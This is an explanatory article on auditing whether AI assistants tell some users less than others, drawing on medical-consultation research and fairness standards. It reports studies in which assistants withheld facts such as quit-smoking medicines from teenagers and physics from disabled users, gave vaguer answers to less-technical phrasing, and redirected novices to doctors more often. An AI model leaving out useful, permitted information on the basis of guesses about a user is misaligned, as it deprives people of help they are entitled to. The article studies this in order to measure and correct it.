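# Measuring and Correcting Differences in How Much AI Assistants Tell Different Users

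## What it means for an assistant to tell some users less

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seldom give two people the same answer. Much of that variation is harmless, and some is useful, since a child and a nurse need different explanations. It becomes a problem when two people need the same information and one of them gets less of it. Decades ago, researchers recorded and coded medical consultations and found that doctors also tell some patients less than others who need the same information. Auditors now look for this pattern in AI assistants.

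In April and May 2026, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues asked six commercial models four questions about quitting smoking, each time with an opening line in which an invented user described themselves (*Same Question, Different Answers*, 2026). One user was a 16-year-old who had moved from vaping to cigarettes, and another was a 40-year-old lung specialist who smoked in secret. When both asked Claude Sonnet how to quit, the teenager's answer suggested a trusted adult, a school nurse or a counsellor, and named no prescription medicine. The specialist's answer named one but dwelt on the shame that health workers who smoke can feel. The researchers checked every answer for seven kinds of fact, including nicotine replacement, prescription drugs, withdrawal symptoms and telephone quit-lines. The teenager got three and the specialist got two. After the researchers added an instruction to give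 every user the core facts, the same model gave the teenager six and the specialist five, so it could provide most of what it had left out.

The comparison is limited because the two invented users differ in age, job and smoking history all at once. The word-matching program that counted the drugs also cannot distinguish those the assistant recommends from those it warns against. Telling the teenager about fewer drugs is partly defensible on medical grounds, since US guidance does not recommend these drugs for minors. But the assistant can still name a drug and explain why doctors do not start with it at sixteen.

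Informativeness is how much correct, relevant and usable information an answer gives the person who asked. The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that cooperative speakers follow a maxim of quantity. *When redundancy is useful* (2019), a study of how speakers describe objects, explains that the maxim asks speakers to be "as informative as is required", but no more. The upper limit matters here too, because informativeness depends on what the person was trying to find out, and adding facts they didn't need does not increase it.

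An informativeness gap is a difference in average informativeness between groups of users. The average matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a single uninformative answer may be due to chance. Yousefi and colleagues ran each combination of model, user and question five times. GPT-5.5 showed a gap by naming prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to middle-aged and retired users. A gap is not necessarily unjust, since some gaps come from tailoring, which means changing an answer to fit what a particular user needs or has asked for.

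### Four ways of telling a user less

The least noticeable way for an assistant to tell some users less is to leave facts out. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 60 low-risk medical questions in several styles, some using accurate medical terms and others expressing the same need in looser, less technical language. Five models answered every version. Medically trained reviewers checked a sample of 230 answers and found no factual errors. Yet answers to the less technical questions contained fewer of the key facts and fewer concrete next steps, which Xu and colleagues call underinformative simplification. The difference appeared in all five models but was small, about 0.12 of a point on a five-point scale. An audit that checked only for errors or refusals would have missed it.

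An assistant can also get facts wrong more often for one group than for another. MIT researchers attached short user biographies to test questions and found more wrong answers and more refusals for users described as having less schooling and weaker English, as MIT News reported in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*.

An answer can also be true but too vague to act on. In a test set from *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), a study of small language models, Thomas is asked what he ate for supper and can reply "Tomato soup" or "A dish". Medical answers can fail in the same way. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a reply to someone who asked which medicines for postpartum depression they could buy. The reply begins by saying that there are many options, and later mentions that a doctor might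 recommend self-help, talking therapy or antidepressants. These lines contain no mistakes, but they don't name a medicine the person could ask about.

Finally, an assistant can decline to answer, either openly or by referring the user to someone else. Yousefi and colleagues counted a redirect whenever an answer contained a phrase such as "talk to your doctor". Gemini 2.5 Flash used such phrases in 69% of its answers to novices and 26% of its answers to self-described experts. But this count overstates refusals, because the model still covered about five of the seven facts on average, and many of its referrals probably accompanied an answer instead of replacing it. An auditor who wants to measure refusals has to check what else the answer contains.

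### Length, reading level, tone and stereotypes

All of these are easier to measure than informativeness, and each can change without it.

A longer answer doesn't necessarily tell the user more. In the smoking tests, Grok 4.3 covered about six of the seven facts in roughly 620 words, while Gemini 2.5 Pro covered fewer than five in more than 1,100. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote slightly longer answers for experts than for novices but included fewer facts in them.

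Reading level can also mislead, because an answer can lose technical content without becoming easier to read. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) put 500 questions from ten subjects to five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), with and without a mention of the user's disability. It measured how much technical content the answers lost, along with their school-grade reading level, a standard score based on sentence and word length. Physics answers lost the most content by the paper's index, yet their reading level hardly changed. When a user mentioned being blind and using a screen reader, one model explained the Higgs boson in terms of an "invisible medium" and left out nearly all the formal physics it had included without that remark. Screen readers can handle properly formatted mathematics, so leaving it out didn't make the answer more accessible.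 An answer can also be easier to read and tell a patient just as much, as when it says "blood thinner" instead of "anticoagulant".

Tone can also change without a reliable change in how much the assistant leaves out. In the same tests, responses were more patronising when prompts mentioned autism, ADHD or dyslexia than when they mentioned sensory or motor disabilities, but the amount of missing content did not reliably differ. Upadhyay and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because some of those prompts hinted that the user preferred plain language.

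Stereotyping concerns what an answer implies about a group of people, so even a complete answer can stereotype. In OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT was more likely to write a story with a female protagonist when the user had a female-sounding name. OpenAI found harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases and no difference in overall quality between names. An assistant could pass a test for stereotypes and still omit facts for some users.

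### How an assistant picks up who is asking

A user cue is anything that indicates who the user may be. The most obvious is a stated identity, such as "I'm a 40-year-old pulmonologist". Names are another, and users often include them when they ask for help with an email or a CV. Every message also has dialect and phrasing, whether or not the user means to reveal anything. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) therefore separates dialect from stated identity, to test whether a penalty for stating an identity persists when only the user's writing suggests it.

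Other cues come from the account. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files, connected apps such as Gmail, and sometimes the account name. A list of sources may appear under an answer, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and any age the user has stated. An adult who has never mentioned their age can therefore get the under-18 version of ChatGPT.

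Subtle cues about a user's identity change the answers assistants give. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations with and without demographic hints in five models. They found a signal in the models' internal activity that correlated with the change in recommendations, at up to 0.87. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tried six kinds of cue on seven models and found that blunt statements of identity produced larger differences than subtler cues. Blunt statements are rarer in real use than names or earlier conversation, so a test that relies on them alone may overstate the differences ordinary users experience.

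Auditors test whether a user cue changes an answer by using matched prompts, which ask for the same thing and differ only in that cue. The auditor writes a question, makes a second copy with the cue added, sends both to the same model under the same settings many times, and compares the averages. Because nothing else differs, a stable difference in the answers must come from the cue. Upadhyay and colleagues used this method, asking each question once in a fresh conversation and then again after a sentence about disability. The smoking prompts are not fully matched, since a retired postal worker and a lung specialist differ in several respects.

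Matching can also fail less visibly when an auditor tests ChatGPT from a personal account, because the answers may draw on months of remembered chats. OpenAI's temporary chats can exclude these if the auditor selects the unpersonalised option at the start. Answers also vary by chance. The content scores of Upadhyay and colleagues measure what the second answer lacks but not what it adds, so even two answers to the same prompt would show some loss. Their average of 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1, therefore mixes the effect of the disclosure with this ordinary variation. Running the unchanged question twice would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

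### How companies make an assistant

An assistant begins as a language model, a program that predicts which piece of text comes next. In pretraining, a company runs the program on an enormous amount of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and adjusts it to improve its predictions. The model learns grammar and facts this way, as well as writers' habits, such as explaining things differently to schoolchildren and specialists. Each prediction depends on the text before it, so a line such as "I'm a 16-year-old" can change everything that follows, even though no programmer wrote a rule about teenagers. Names and memories work the same way once the company's software adds them to the model's input.

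A freshly pretrained model continues text and is not yet very good at answering questions. Companies usually train it on examples of good answers first, and then use preference training, which trains it towards answers that human or AI raters prefer. Raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so the company normally uses the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. The assistant then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well. Companies also train on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, but advice to a worried patient seldom has such a result.

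In preference training, a rater typically compares two answers for one user. Nobody compares the teenager's answer with the specialist's, so a gap between them can persist even if each judgement looks sensible. It is harder to establish whether preference training causes such gaps. Yousefi and colleagues could not inspect the six commercial models and leave open whether the differences came from training data, human feedback or safety filters.

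### Why users seldom find out

A user sees only one answer and can't tell what someone else was told in reply to the same question. A refusal is visible, and a false statement may contradict something the user reads later. DeLucia and colleagues point out that an omission gives no such sign, so a reply that describes a medicine's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction looks complete. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) raises the same concern about mental health, where people in distress may act on an incomplete answer. Assistants also often answer in lists, which makes the problem worse because a list seems to cover everything, as *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (2025) observes.

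People who suspect that an assistant has simplified its answer have to ask again for the full version or hide the detail that prompted the simplification. Upadhyay and colleagues call this extra work an "inclusion tax" on disabled users. The need to hide details also undercuts the common advice to tell an assistant more about yourself to get better help.

These answers now matter a good deal to many people. In a survey of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Among those users with household incomes under $40,000, about a third gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Of the users who had asked about physical health, 58% later consulted a professional, as did 42% of those who had asked about mental health, and the rest may have sought no further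 advice.

It is less certain that the people who depend most on assistants are the least able to notice what is missing. When KFF (2026) polled again in May, about three in ten adults at every level of income and education used AI for health information at least monthly, so poorer people do not use it more. Graduates and people on high incomes were more confident that they could tell true health information from false, but confidence is a weak measure of ability. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) provides better evidence, from an experiment in which people searched for answers with a chatbot. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more did worse, while scepticism and digital literacy helped. The experiment tested false answers, however, and even a sceptic has less reason to suspect a problem when an answer only leaves something out.

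## How studies of recorded medical consultations measured information-giving

To find out whether doctors told some patients less than others, researchers had to record consultations and measure how much information doctors gave. Each patient, like each user of an AI assistant, hears only the explanation given to them, and doctors' own estimates can be wrong. Howard Waitzkin, who published an analysis of 336 recorded visits in 1985, found that doctors overestimated the time they spent informing patients. *The information-giving skills of resident physicians* (Ishikawa, Son and colleagues, 2017) cites him for the broader point that doctors also think their explanations are more complete and effective than they are.

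### From a recording to a count

Researchers first record the consultation on audio or video. Some teams transcribe the recording and others code it as they listen. Either way, a coder divides the talk into utterances. An utterance is usually the smallest stretch of speech that conveys a complete thought, so "Your blood sugar was high, and we'll repeat the test next month" contains two. A coder who splits speech more finely will credit the same doctor with more information.

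The coder then assigns each utterance to a category. The most widely used scheme is the Roter Interaction Analysis System, which Debra Roter of Johns Hopkins University developed for medical visits. *Parent Race and Communication During Elective Pediatric Surgery Consultations* (Lowe, Beach and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's 37 codes as exhaustive and mutually exclusive, meaning that every utterance gets exactly one code.

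The system's "gives information" category covers "statements that do not explicitly direct the other's behavior". These present content neutrally or describe what the speaker or clinic staff will do, and the system sorts them by topic, such as the medical condition, the treatment or the patient's lifestyle. By this definition, "This drug can upset your stomach" gives information, but "Take it with food" does not, because it directs the patient. Patients learn from both, so the category captures only part of what doctors tell them.

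Researchers can add their own codes. Ishikawa and colleagues had 25 junior doctors in Tokyo explain a glucose test to volunteers playing the patient, and marked whether the doctor gave each piece of information in response to something the patient had said. In interviews of about ten minutes, the doctors made 43 information-giving statements on average, roughly a third of their talk. About half of these statements were responses to the patient, but the share ranged from 13% to 83% across doctors.

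Finally, researchers total the utterances for each consultation and compare groups of patients. They have to allow for similarities among the same doctor's visits. In the study by Lowe and colleagues, 22 clinicians saw 153 families, and one clinician accounted for 24 of the visits. If a terse doctor sees most of the poorer patients, those patients will get less information even if the doctor is equally terse with everyone. Statistical models can account for this clustering. Bao and colleagues, for example, used survey data on cancer screening to separate differences between doctors from differences within one doctor's practice.

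### Checking that coders agree

A coder has to make many small judgements, and if two coders judge differently, a gap between patients may only reflect who coded which tape. Researchers therefore have two people code a sample of the consultations independently. The percentage of utterances on which they agree is a flattering measure, because even coders who labelled at random would agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

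kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 utterances gives information:

| | Coder B: information | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: information | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Coder A: other | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

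The coders agree on 32 + 52 = 84 utterances, so observed agreement is 0.84. Each of them chose "information" 40% of the time. By chance, they would both choose it for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of utterances and both choose "other" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so chance agreement is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.67.

If each coder instead marks only 10 utterances as information, they might both mark only 2 of the same ones. They would still agree on 84 of the 100 utterances, because neither marked the other 82. But chance agreement is now 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.11. A high percentage of agreement is therefore weak evidence of reliable coding when coders are looking for something uncommon, such as a warning about a drug interaction.

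In Richard Street's 1991 study of 41 primary care patients, the coders reached a kappa of 0.84 on how to divide the talk into utterances. Verlinde, De Laender and colleagues (2012) list his other reliability figures in *The social gradient in doctor-patient communication*: 0.82 for doctors' information-giving, 0.75 for patients' displays of emotion, and 0.96 for patients' questions, which are easier to recognise than emotions.

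Some teams compare coders' totals for each consultation instead of their labels for individual utterances. Ishikawa and colleagues did this using the intra-class correlation, which averaged 0.91. Comparing totals is a looser test, since two coders can reach the same total by marking different utterances.

Good agreement between coders also doesn't rule out a shared bias. The single coder in Lowe and colleagues' study had more than ten years' experience and never saw the parents' questionnaires, but could hear the parents' voices and might have guessed their race. If a second coder had made the same guess and held the same expectations, the two could have made the same errors and still agreed closely.

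### Social class and education

In 1980 David Pendleton and Stephen Bochner published a study of 79 videotaped general practice consultations in England. They distinguished explanations that doctors volunteered from answers to patients' questions, and found that doctors volunteered more to patients of higher social class. According to Verlinde and colleagues, the difference did not depend on the type of medical problem. Pendleton and Bochner suggested that doctors saw working-class patients as less interested in information and more hesitant to ask for it. If so, the doctors were probably wrong about their interest. Cooper and Roter point out in *Patient-Provider Communication* that patients of different classes say they want similar amounts of information.

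Waitzkin's study of 336 visits to 34 American doctors found a similar result on a larger scale. Patients with more education or from a higher social class got more of the doctor's time and more explanations, including more in plain language. When Waitzkin analysed several patient characteristics together, education mattered more than class.

Doctors on the same tapes told women more than they told men, and a separate analysis by Wallen, Waitzkin and Stoeckle attributed this largely to the women's questions. Women asked more questions overall, and more after the doctor had explained something. Pendleton and Bochner found the same link between women's questions and the information they received. The class difference in their consultations, however, appeared in explanations that doctors gave without being asked.

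In Street's study of 41 patients, doctors gave more information to patients who asked questions, offered opinions or showed emotion. They also gave better-educated patients more information about their diagnosis and health. Better-educated patients did not ask more questions, so questions can't explain why they received more information, although their greater expressiveness might. A sample this small could easily miss a modest link between education and questions, and Street did find one in a later study of 115 children's consultations. In that study, parents' communication predicted the doctors' responses better than their personal characteristics did.

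Hall, Roter and Katz statistically pooled the results of the early studies in a meta-analysis published in 1988. Roter (1991), in *The influence of patient characteristics on communication*, reports that the meta-analysis found a combined Z of 2.39 (P < .01) for the link between social class and information. The researchers converted each study's result to a Z score, which measures how far the result lies from what would be expected by chance, then added the scores and divided by the square root of the number of studies. Four studies with a Z of only 1.2 each, none convincing alone, would combine to 4.8 ÷ 2 = 2.4. The combined Z is therefore good evidence that doctors gave more information to patients of higher social class, but it doesn't measure how much more.

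The meta-analysis had much less evidence on race. Few studies had compared white and non-white patients directly, so the researchers compared three studies of white patients with four of non-white patients. White patients tended to get more information, but the difference was not statistically significant (P < .15), and the clinics may have differed in other ways.

In a much larger study in 2006, *Cancer communication patterns and the influence of patient characteristics*, Siminoff, Graham and Gordon analysed first consultations between 405 women with newly diagnosed breast cancer and 58 oncologists at 14 practices. They found racial differences in almost every category of talk, and white patients' visits contained more utterances. According to Verlinde and colleagues, oncologists also gave more biomedical information to patients with higher incomes and more education. But white, younger,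 richer and better-educated patients also asked more questions. The oncologists may have been responding to those questions, or the patients may have felt freer to question an oncologist who was already telling them more.

### Race and participation in lung cancer consultations

Gordon, Street and colleagues (2006), in *Racial differences in doctors' information-giving and patients' participation*, tried to separate the information doctors volunteered to Black and white patients from the information patients prompted them to give. They recorded consultations with 137 patients who had lung cancer or lung nodules, at a large Veterans Affairs hospital in the southern United States between 2001 and 2004. All the patients had come to a surgery or cancer clinic for a first treatment recommendation. Black and white patients were similar in age, sex, marital status and health, so differences in medical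 need are unlikely to explain much of any difference in how much doctors told them.

The team transcribed the tapes, split the transcripts into utterances, and counted those in which the doctor gave information and those in which patients or their companions participated actively by asking questions, expressing concerns or making assertions. Doctors gave Black patients and their companions an average of 49.3 information utterances, compared with 87.3 for white patients and their companions. Black patients and their companions produced 21.4 active participation utterances, compared with 37.2 for white patients and their companions. Both differences were statistically significant (P < .001).

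Black patients thus heard 44% fewer information utterances, and they and their companions participated 42% less. Dividing the averages gives about 2.3 information utterances for every participation utterance in both groups, which hints at what the statistical adjustment would find. In simplified form, Gordon and colleagues fitted this model:

information = a + b × participation + c × race + other factors

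Here *b* is the extra information that goes with each additional participation utterance. The important number is *c*, the gap between Black and white patients who participated equally and were alike in the other factors. The model also allowed for clustering by doctor. After these adjustments, race no longer predicted how much information patients received (P = .54). If the true value of *c* were zero, about half of such studies would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero by chance.

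The researchers repeated the analysis for patients whose doctor was of a different race. These patients also received less information and participated less, and the difference in information again disappeared after adjustment.

The result is evidence against the idea that doctors gave Black patients much less information than equally active white patients. It also gives some reason to think that coaching patients to ask more might narrow the gap. But Black patients still heard 38 fewer pieces of information than white patients about a possible or confirmed cancer, and adjusting for participation does not change that. Participation is a mediator, a factor through which a group difference acts. Holding it constant leaves out the part of the gap that arises through participation, and that part may be just as harmful to patients as the rest.

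The adjustment also doesn't clear the doctors of responsibility, because patients' participation depends partly on how doctors treat them. In another of Street's studies, with 279 patients, people participated more when their doctor encouraged them to and spoke supportively. If a doctor seems hurried with Black patients, and they then ask fewer questions and hear less, adjusting for participation would count the missing information as an effect of low participation, although the doctor's manner caused it. Cooper and Roter warn that statistical controls often can't justify strong causal claims in observational comparisons like this, since doctor and patient influence each other throughout the visit.

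The P value of .54 also doesn't rule out a difference in treatment, because a test with 137 patients could miss a moderate one. The model included other variables besides participation. Black patients were somewhat less likely to have studied beyond high school or to bring a companion (P = .06 for these differences), and a companion is another person who can ask questions. Gordon and colleagues still saw a problem. They described a pattern in which Black patients prompt doctors less, doctors respond with less information, and the patients' passivity may continue as a result.

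### Contrary results and what the reviews found

Many of the studies that found no gap, or a gap in the opposite direction, relied on patients' own reports. Piette, Schillinger and colleagues interviewed 752 patients by telephone and found that those with less education reported better communication, both in general and about diabetes. Verlinde and colleagues suggest that these patients may have expected less or felt uncomfortable criticising their doctors, in which case their ratings are a poor guide to what the doctors told them. But doctors may also have spent more time with patients who seemed to need more explanation, which would be a real exception to the usual pattern.

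Fiscella and colleagues found support for the more sceptical reading of such ratings. They placed observers in family doctors' surgeries and gathered data on 2,538 patients. With less-educated patients, doctors spent less of the visit answering questions, finding out what the patients knew and negotiating with them, and slightly more of it physically examining them and giving advice about diet. These patients were also less likely to get what they had expected from the visit, yet they were as satisfied as other patients. Martin and colleagues found a similar mismatch in questionnaires about 1,972 patients. Doctors reported explaining more to patients of higher social class, but the patients' own reports showed no such difference.

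Which patients are told more can also depend on the subject. Taira and colleagues surveyed 6,549 employees and found that, among patients with health risks, doctors discussed diet and exercise more with those on high incomes and smoking more with those on low incomes. In 140 visits that Stewart taped, doctors gave university-educated patients more justification for their prescriptions and other patients more emotional support.

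The evidence on class and education is fairly consistent. Verlinde and colleagues reviewed 20 papers from a search covering 1965 to 2011 and concluded that doctors give patients of lower social class less information about diagnosis and treatment. They could not pool the results into a single estimate because the studies measured class and communication in too many different ways.

The evidence on race is harder to interpret. Shen, Peterson and colleagues (2017) reviewed 40 American studies in *The Effects of Race and Racial Concordance on Patient-Physician Communication* and concluded that Black patients consistently received less information than white patients. But only six of the studies measured information-giving, and three of those relied on patients' reports instead of recordings. A broader review, *The Relationship of Patient Ethnicity/Race to Physician-Patient Communication* (2025),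 covers 79 studies and several ethnic groups. About three-quarters of the analyses found no difference in how doctors communicated, about a fifth found worse communication with minority patients, and a few found better communication with Black and Hispanic patients.

These reviews conflict less than they seem to, because the newer one counts every aspect of communication, including tone and patients' impressions. Most of its analyses could find no difference even if clinicians gave some patients less information. A tally of analyses also gives small studies, which can miss real gaps, the same weight as large ones. Still, the gap in the lung cancer clinics can't be assumed to be typical. In the children's surgery consultations that Lowe and colleagues recorded, clinicians said about as much to Black parents as to white parents. They made 1.8 statements for each statement by a Black parent,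 and 1.4 for each by a white parent. Before adjustment for age, insurance and other characteristics, this difference was mainly because Black parents spoke less.

### From consultations to AI assistants

An auditor can easily apply most of this method to an AI assistant. The conversation is already in writing, and the auditor can divide each answer into statements, have two people code them and calculate kappa. If a language model does the coding, kappa can measure how closely it agrees with a human coder. Hiding the user's identity from the coders is also easier because they don't hear a voice, but the auditor must first remove phrases such as "as a nurse, you will know" from the answers.

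An auditor who asks 20 questions 50 times each has 1,000 answers but only 20 questions, and one odd question can produce a gap that wouldn't appear with others. The analysis should therefore treat answers to the same question as a cluster, much as clinical researchers do with visits to the same doctor.

Counting utterances transfers less well, because it doesn't measure their value. A doctor who repeats one fact three times can score three utterances, and the definition of "gives information" doesn't require the information to be correct. Broad categories can also hide an important omission. In a study of 108 primary care patients by Ghods and colleagues (included in the review by Shen and colleagues), the number of biomedical and psychosocial statements did not differ by race, but doctors made 4.3 statements about depression in visits with Black patients, compared with 13.4 in visits with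 white patients.

Some kinds of statement are also more valuable to the listener than others. When Ishikawa and colleagues asked their simulated patients to rate the doctors, the total amount of information made no clear difference to satisfaction. Doctors with higher ratings gave more information in response to the patient (25 statements against 16) and more often explained the reasons for their advice (8 against 5), but both findings rest on only 25 interviews. Admitting uncertainty can also be valuable, since it helps a patient judge how far to rely on a recommendation. *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* (2000), a study of 216 patients, found that doctors expressed uncertainty more often with patients who had more education and asked more questions.

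The problem is likely to be worse with assistants, which can easily fill a page with statements. Only counting statements would reward padding, so an auditor needs to decide before the test which facts a good answer should contain.

Auditors have a great advantage over clinical researchers because they can use matched prompts. Studies of real consultations can't do this, since a patient can't repeat a visit as a person of another class or race with a doctor who doesn't remember the first visit. The nearest clinical equivalent is an experiment with recorded or acted patients. Krupat and colleagues showed doctors randomly assigned videos of women seeking care for breast cancer, varying the women's social characteristics, health and assertiveness. Assertive behaviour made doctors more likely to order full tumour staging (tests of how far a cancer has spread) for Black women and women of lower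 social status, but not for white or higher-status women. The experiment could support a causal conclusion, but it measured which tests doctors would order, not what they would tell the patient.

With matched prompts, differences in participation can't explain a gap in the first answer, so auditors don't need a regression like the one in the lung cancer study to rule that out. But this test doesn't measure what happens after the first answer. Users who ask fewer follow-up questions may end a conversation knowing much less, even if the assistant gave everyone the same first reply. To detect this gap, auditors have to record whole conversations and code both sides, as the clinical researchers did.

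## Deciding which differences are justified

After measuring a gap, an auditor must still decide whether it should be closed. An auditor who counted every difference as a fault would push assistants towards giving everyone the same answer. Health researchers and computer scientists have proposed several standards for separating unjust differences from acceptable ones. None fits AI assistants perfectly, but together they provide most of what an auditor needs.

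### Equal care for equal need

The most familiar standard in health policy is equal care for equal need. Margaret Whitehead's *The concepts and principles of equity and health* (1992) discusses this standard while examining the equity policy of the World Health Organization's European members. It distinguishes inevitable differences in health from unnecessary and unfair ones, and considers access to care, use of care and quality of care. Access to AI assistants can look equal because everyone types into the same box, while the quality of the answers differs.

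Culyer (2001), in *Equity*, distinguishes horizontal equity, which means treating people alike when they are alike in the relevant respects, from vertical equity, which means treating people differently in proportion to their relevant differences. An assistant should tell two people newly diagnosed with diabetes the same basic facts about it. If one of them also has kidney disease, giving both the same answer would be inequitable, because that person should hear more about which medicines to avoid.

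Whether a difference is justified then depends on which respects are relevant. Culyer notes that race, religion and gender usually are not, though a religious rule about food can be a legitimate reason to treat a patient differently. He argues that need is relevant, provided that anyone who says a patient needs something can also say what purpose it would serve. By that reasoning, a user needs a fact only if it could improve what they understand, decide or do, so an assistant does not deprive them of anything by leaving out a useless fact.

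OHE (2001), a British health economics organisation, points out that health inequalities may widen even under a standard of equal access for equal need, because better-informed and better-educated people may be more adept at using the services available. An assistant that answered every question equally well could have the same effect if some users know better questions to ask.

### Setting aside need and preference

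*Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 Institute of Medicine report requested by the US Congress, defined a disparity in health care as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to access, clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment. Under this definition, a raw gap between groups is not enough to show a disparity. For example, if one group has fewer operations because fewer of its members want them, the difference is not a disparity.

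A footnote limits this exception to preferences based on "a full and accurate understanding of treatment options". A patient who declines an operation after a poor explanation has not expressed a preference in this sense, and the committee says that such uninformed choices may themselves be a source of disparities. The footnote matters even more for information than for surgery, because an assistant can make users seem uninterested in a topic by never mentioning it.

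The definition is less helpful on money and schooling because the committee set aside insurance, income and education. It admitted that this was artificial, since these factors overlap so heavily with race. An auditor who copied the definition unchanged might ignore a gap between users on free and paid plans, or between graduates and people who left school early, but the principle of equal care for equal need covers both.

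### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists have tried to state fairness precisely enough for a program to satisfy it. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, were concerned with programs that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. On their definition, a program treats someone fairly if it would have given the same output, with the same probabilities, had that person belonged to a different group:

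P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

This must hold for every possible output *y* and every other value *a′* of the protected attribute *A*, such as race. The person's actual value of *A* is *a*, *X* covers the other observable facts about them, *U* covers background factors that nothing else in the model causes, and *Ŷ* is the program's output. The left side is the probability of output *y* for the person as they are. The right side is the probability of the same output for the same person in an imagined world where *A* was *a′*, *U* was unchanged, and everything that *A* influences had changed accordingly.

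Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer can remove the unfairness by including race in the calculation, which can then separate the two reasons for owning a red car. Similarly, deleting names and stated identities from an assistant's prompts can still leave dialect and spelling, which carry much of the same information.

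Matched prompts test something narrower than this definition, because they change only the cue. In the definition's hypothetical, a user with more schooling might also have phrased the question differently, mentioned other symptoms and asked a follow-up. An assistant can therefore pass a matched-prompt test on stated education and still give less-educated people worse answers.

The definition also leaves three things for the auditor to supply. The auditor must decide which attributes deserve protection, a choice that Kusner and colleagues take as given, and provide a causal model of how those attributes affect everything else, which they call a strong assumption. The auditor must also set a standard for answer quality, because the definition doesn't include one. An assistant that gave everyone the same useless answer would satisfy it, so the definition permits levelling down, which means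 closing a gap by making answers worse for the better-served group.

Applied strictly, counterfactual fairness would forbid some sensible differences. Sex affects which cancer screening a person needs, so a good answer about screening should depend on it. Kusner and colleagues allow for variants in which an attribute may influence the output along some causal paths but not others. An auditor could accept sex influencing the answer through medical need, but not through an assumption about what women want to know.

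### An ordered test

An auditor who finds that an assistant gave one user a fact it omitted for another can combine these standards into five questions. The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Would the omitted fact help this user too? If it would not, the difference follows need and the test ends there.
2. Did the user ask for less? A clear request for a shorter or narrower answer normally justifies one, as long as the user has some idea of what they are giving up. A guess about what the user would like is not a request.
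3. Is the cue evidence about this person, or only about a group? "I've been on this drug for a year" is evidence about what one person knows. A first name or a dialect is at best evidence about an average, and an average is a poor reason to keep a useful fact from somebody.
4. Could the presentation change and the content stay? Even good evidence about the person may justify only simpler words, a different example or a shorter explanation.
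5. Does a reason of age or safety apply to everyone in the same position? Such a reason can justify an omission that the earlier questions would condemn, but only if the assistant applies it consistently and only as far as the reason extends.

The answer should therefore include a useful fact unless the user declined it or there is a consistent age or safety reason to leave it out. When the auditor can't tell whether a fact would help, they can compare the consequences of wrongly including it and wrongly omitting it. An unnecessary sentence takes a few seconds to read, while a missing warning can lead to serious harm. This argument supports including a short list of important facts, but not every conceivable detail, because readers can miss the important facts in a very long answer.

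### Five cases

Suppose a man writes that he doesn't read well and asks what his new blood thinner is for. He needs the same facts as anyone else starting the drug, in easier words. The assistant should use short sentences and everyday terms, and still tell him which signs of bleeding are urgent. *Some Advice for Physicians and Other Clinicians* quotes an American national standard for health services that supports this approach, under which care should be "effective, equitable, understandable, and respectful" and should respond to patients' health literacy. Plain wording can make an answer longer, because explaining a technical term can take more space than using it. If the full answer becomes too long, the assistant can put the urgent facts first and offer the rest. When the only cue is bad spelling, the assistant has less reason to simplify its wording and still no reason to omit facts.

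The teenager who smokes and isn't told about prescription medicines is a harder case. Yousefi and colleagues point out that the US guidance against recommending these medicines to minors reflects a lack of evidence. The task force responsible for it concluded that it could not weigh the benefits and harms for school-aged children and adolescents, which is different from finding the drugs harmful. A recent randomised trial found that adding the drug varenicline to counselling substantially increased the number of 16-to-25-year-olds who stopped vaping. Knowing the drug's name could therefore help a 16-year-old, if only by giving them something to raise with a doctor. Age is a fact about this user and a reason that applies to every 16-year-old, so it justifies not recommending the drug, but it doesn't justify leaving out the name.

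The pattern runs the other way with self-described experts, and in the smoking audit most models gave them fewer facts than they gave novices. Some of this is reasonable, since a cardiologist asking about a drug interaction doesn't need to be told what a heart rhythm is. But a claim of expertise is much better evidence of what someone has studied than of what they have considered doing themselves. Yousefi and colleagues give the example of a lung specialist who knows that varenicline exists but has never looked into taking it. One sentence listing the standard treatments would remind him of the option without lecturing him. The researchers worry less about this gap than the teenager's, and specialists do have other sources.

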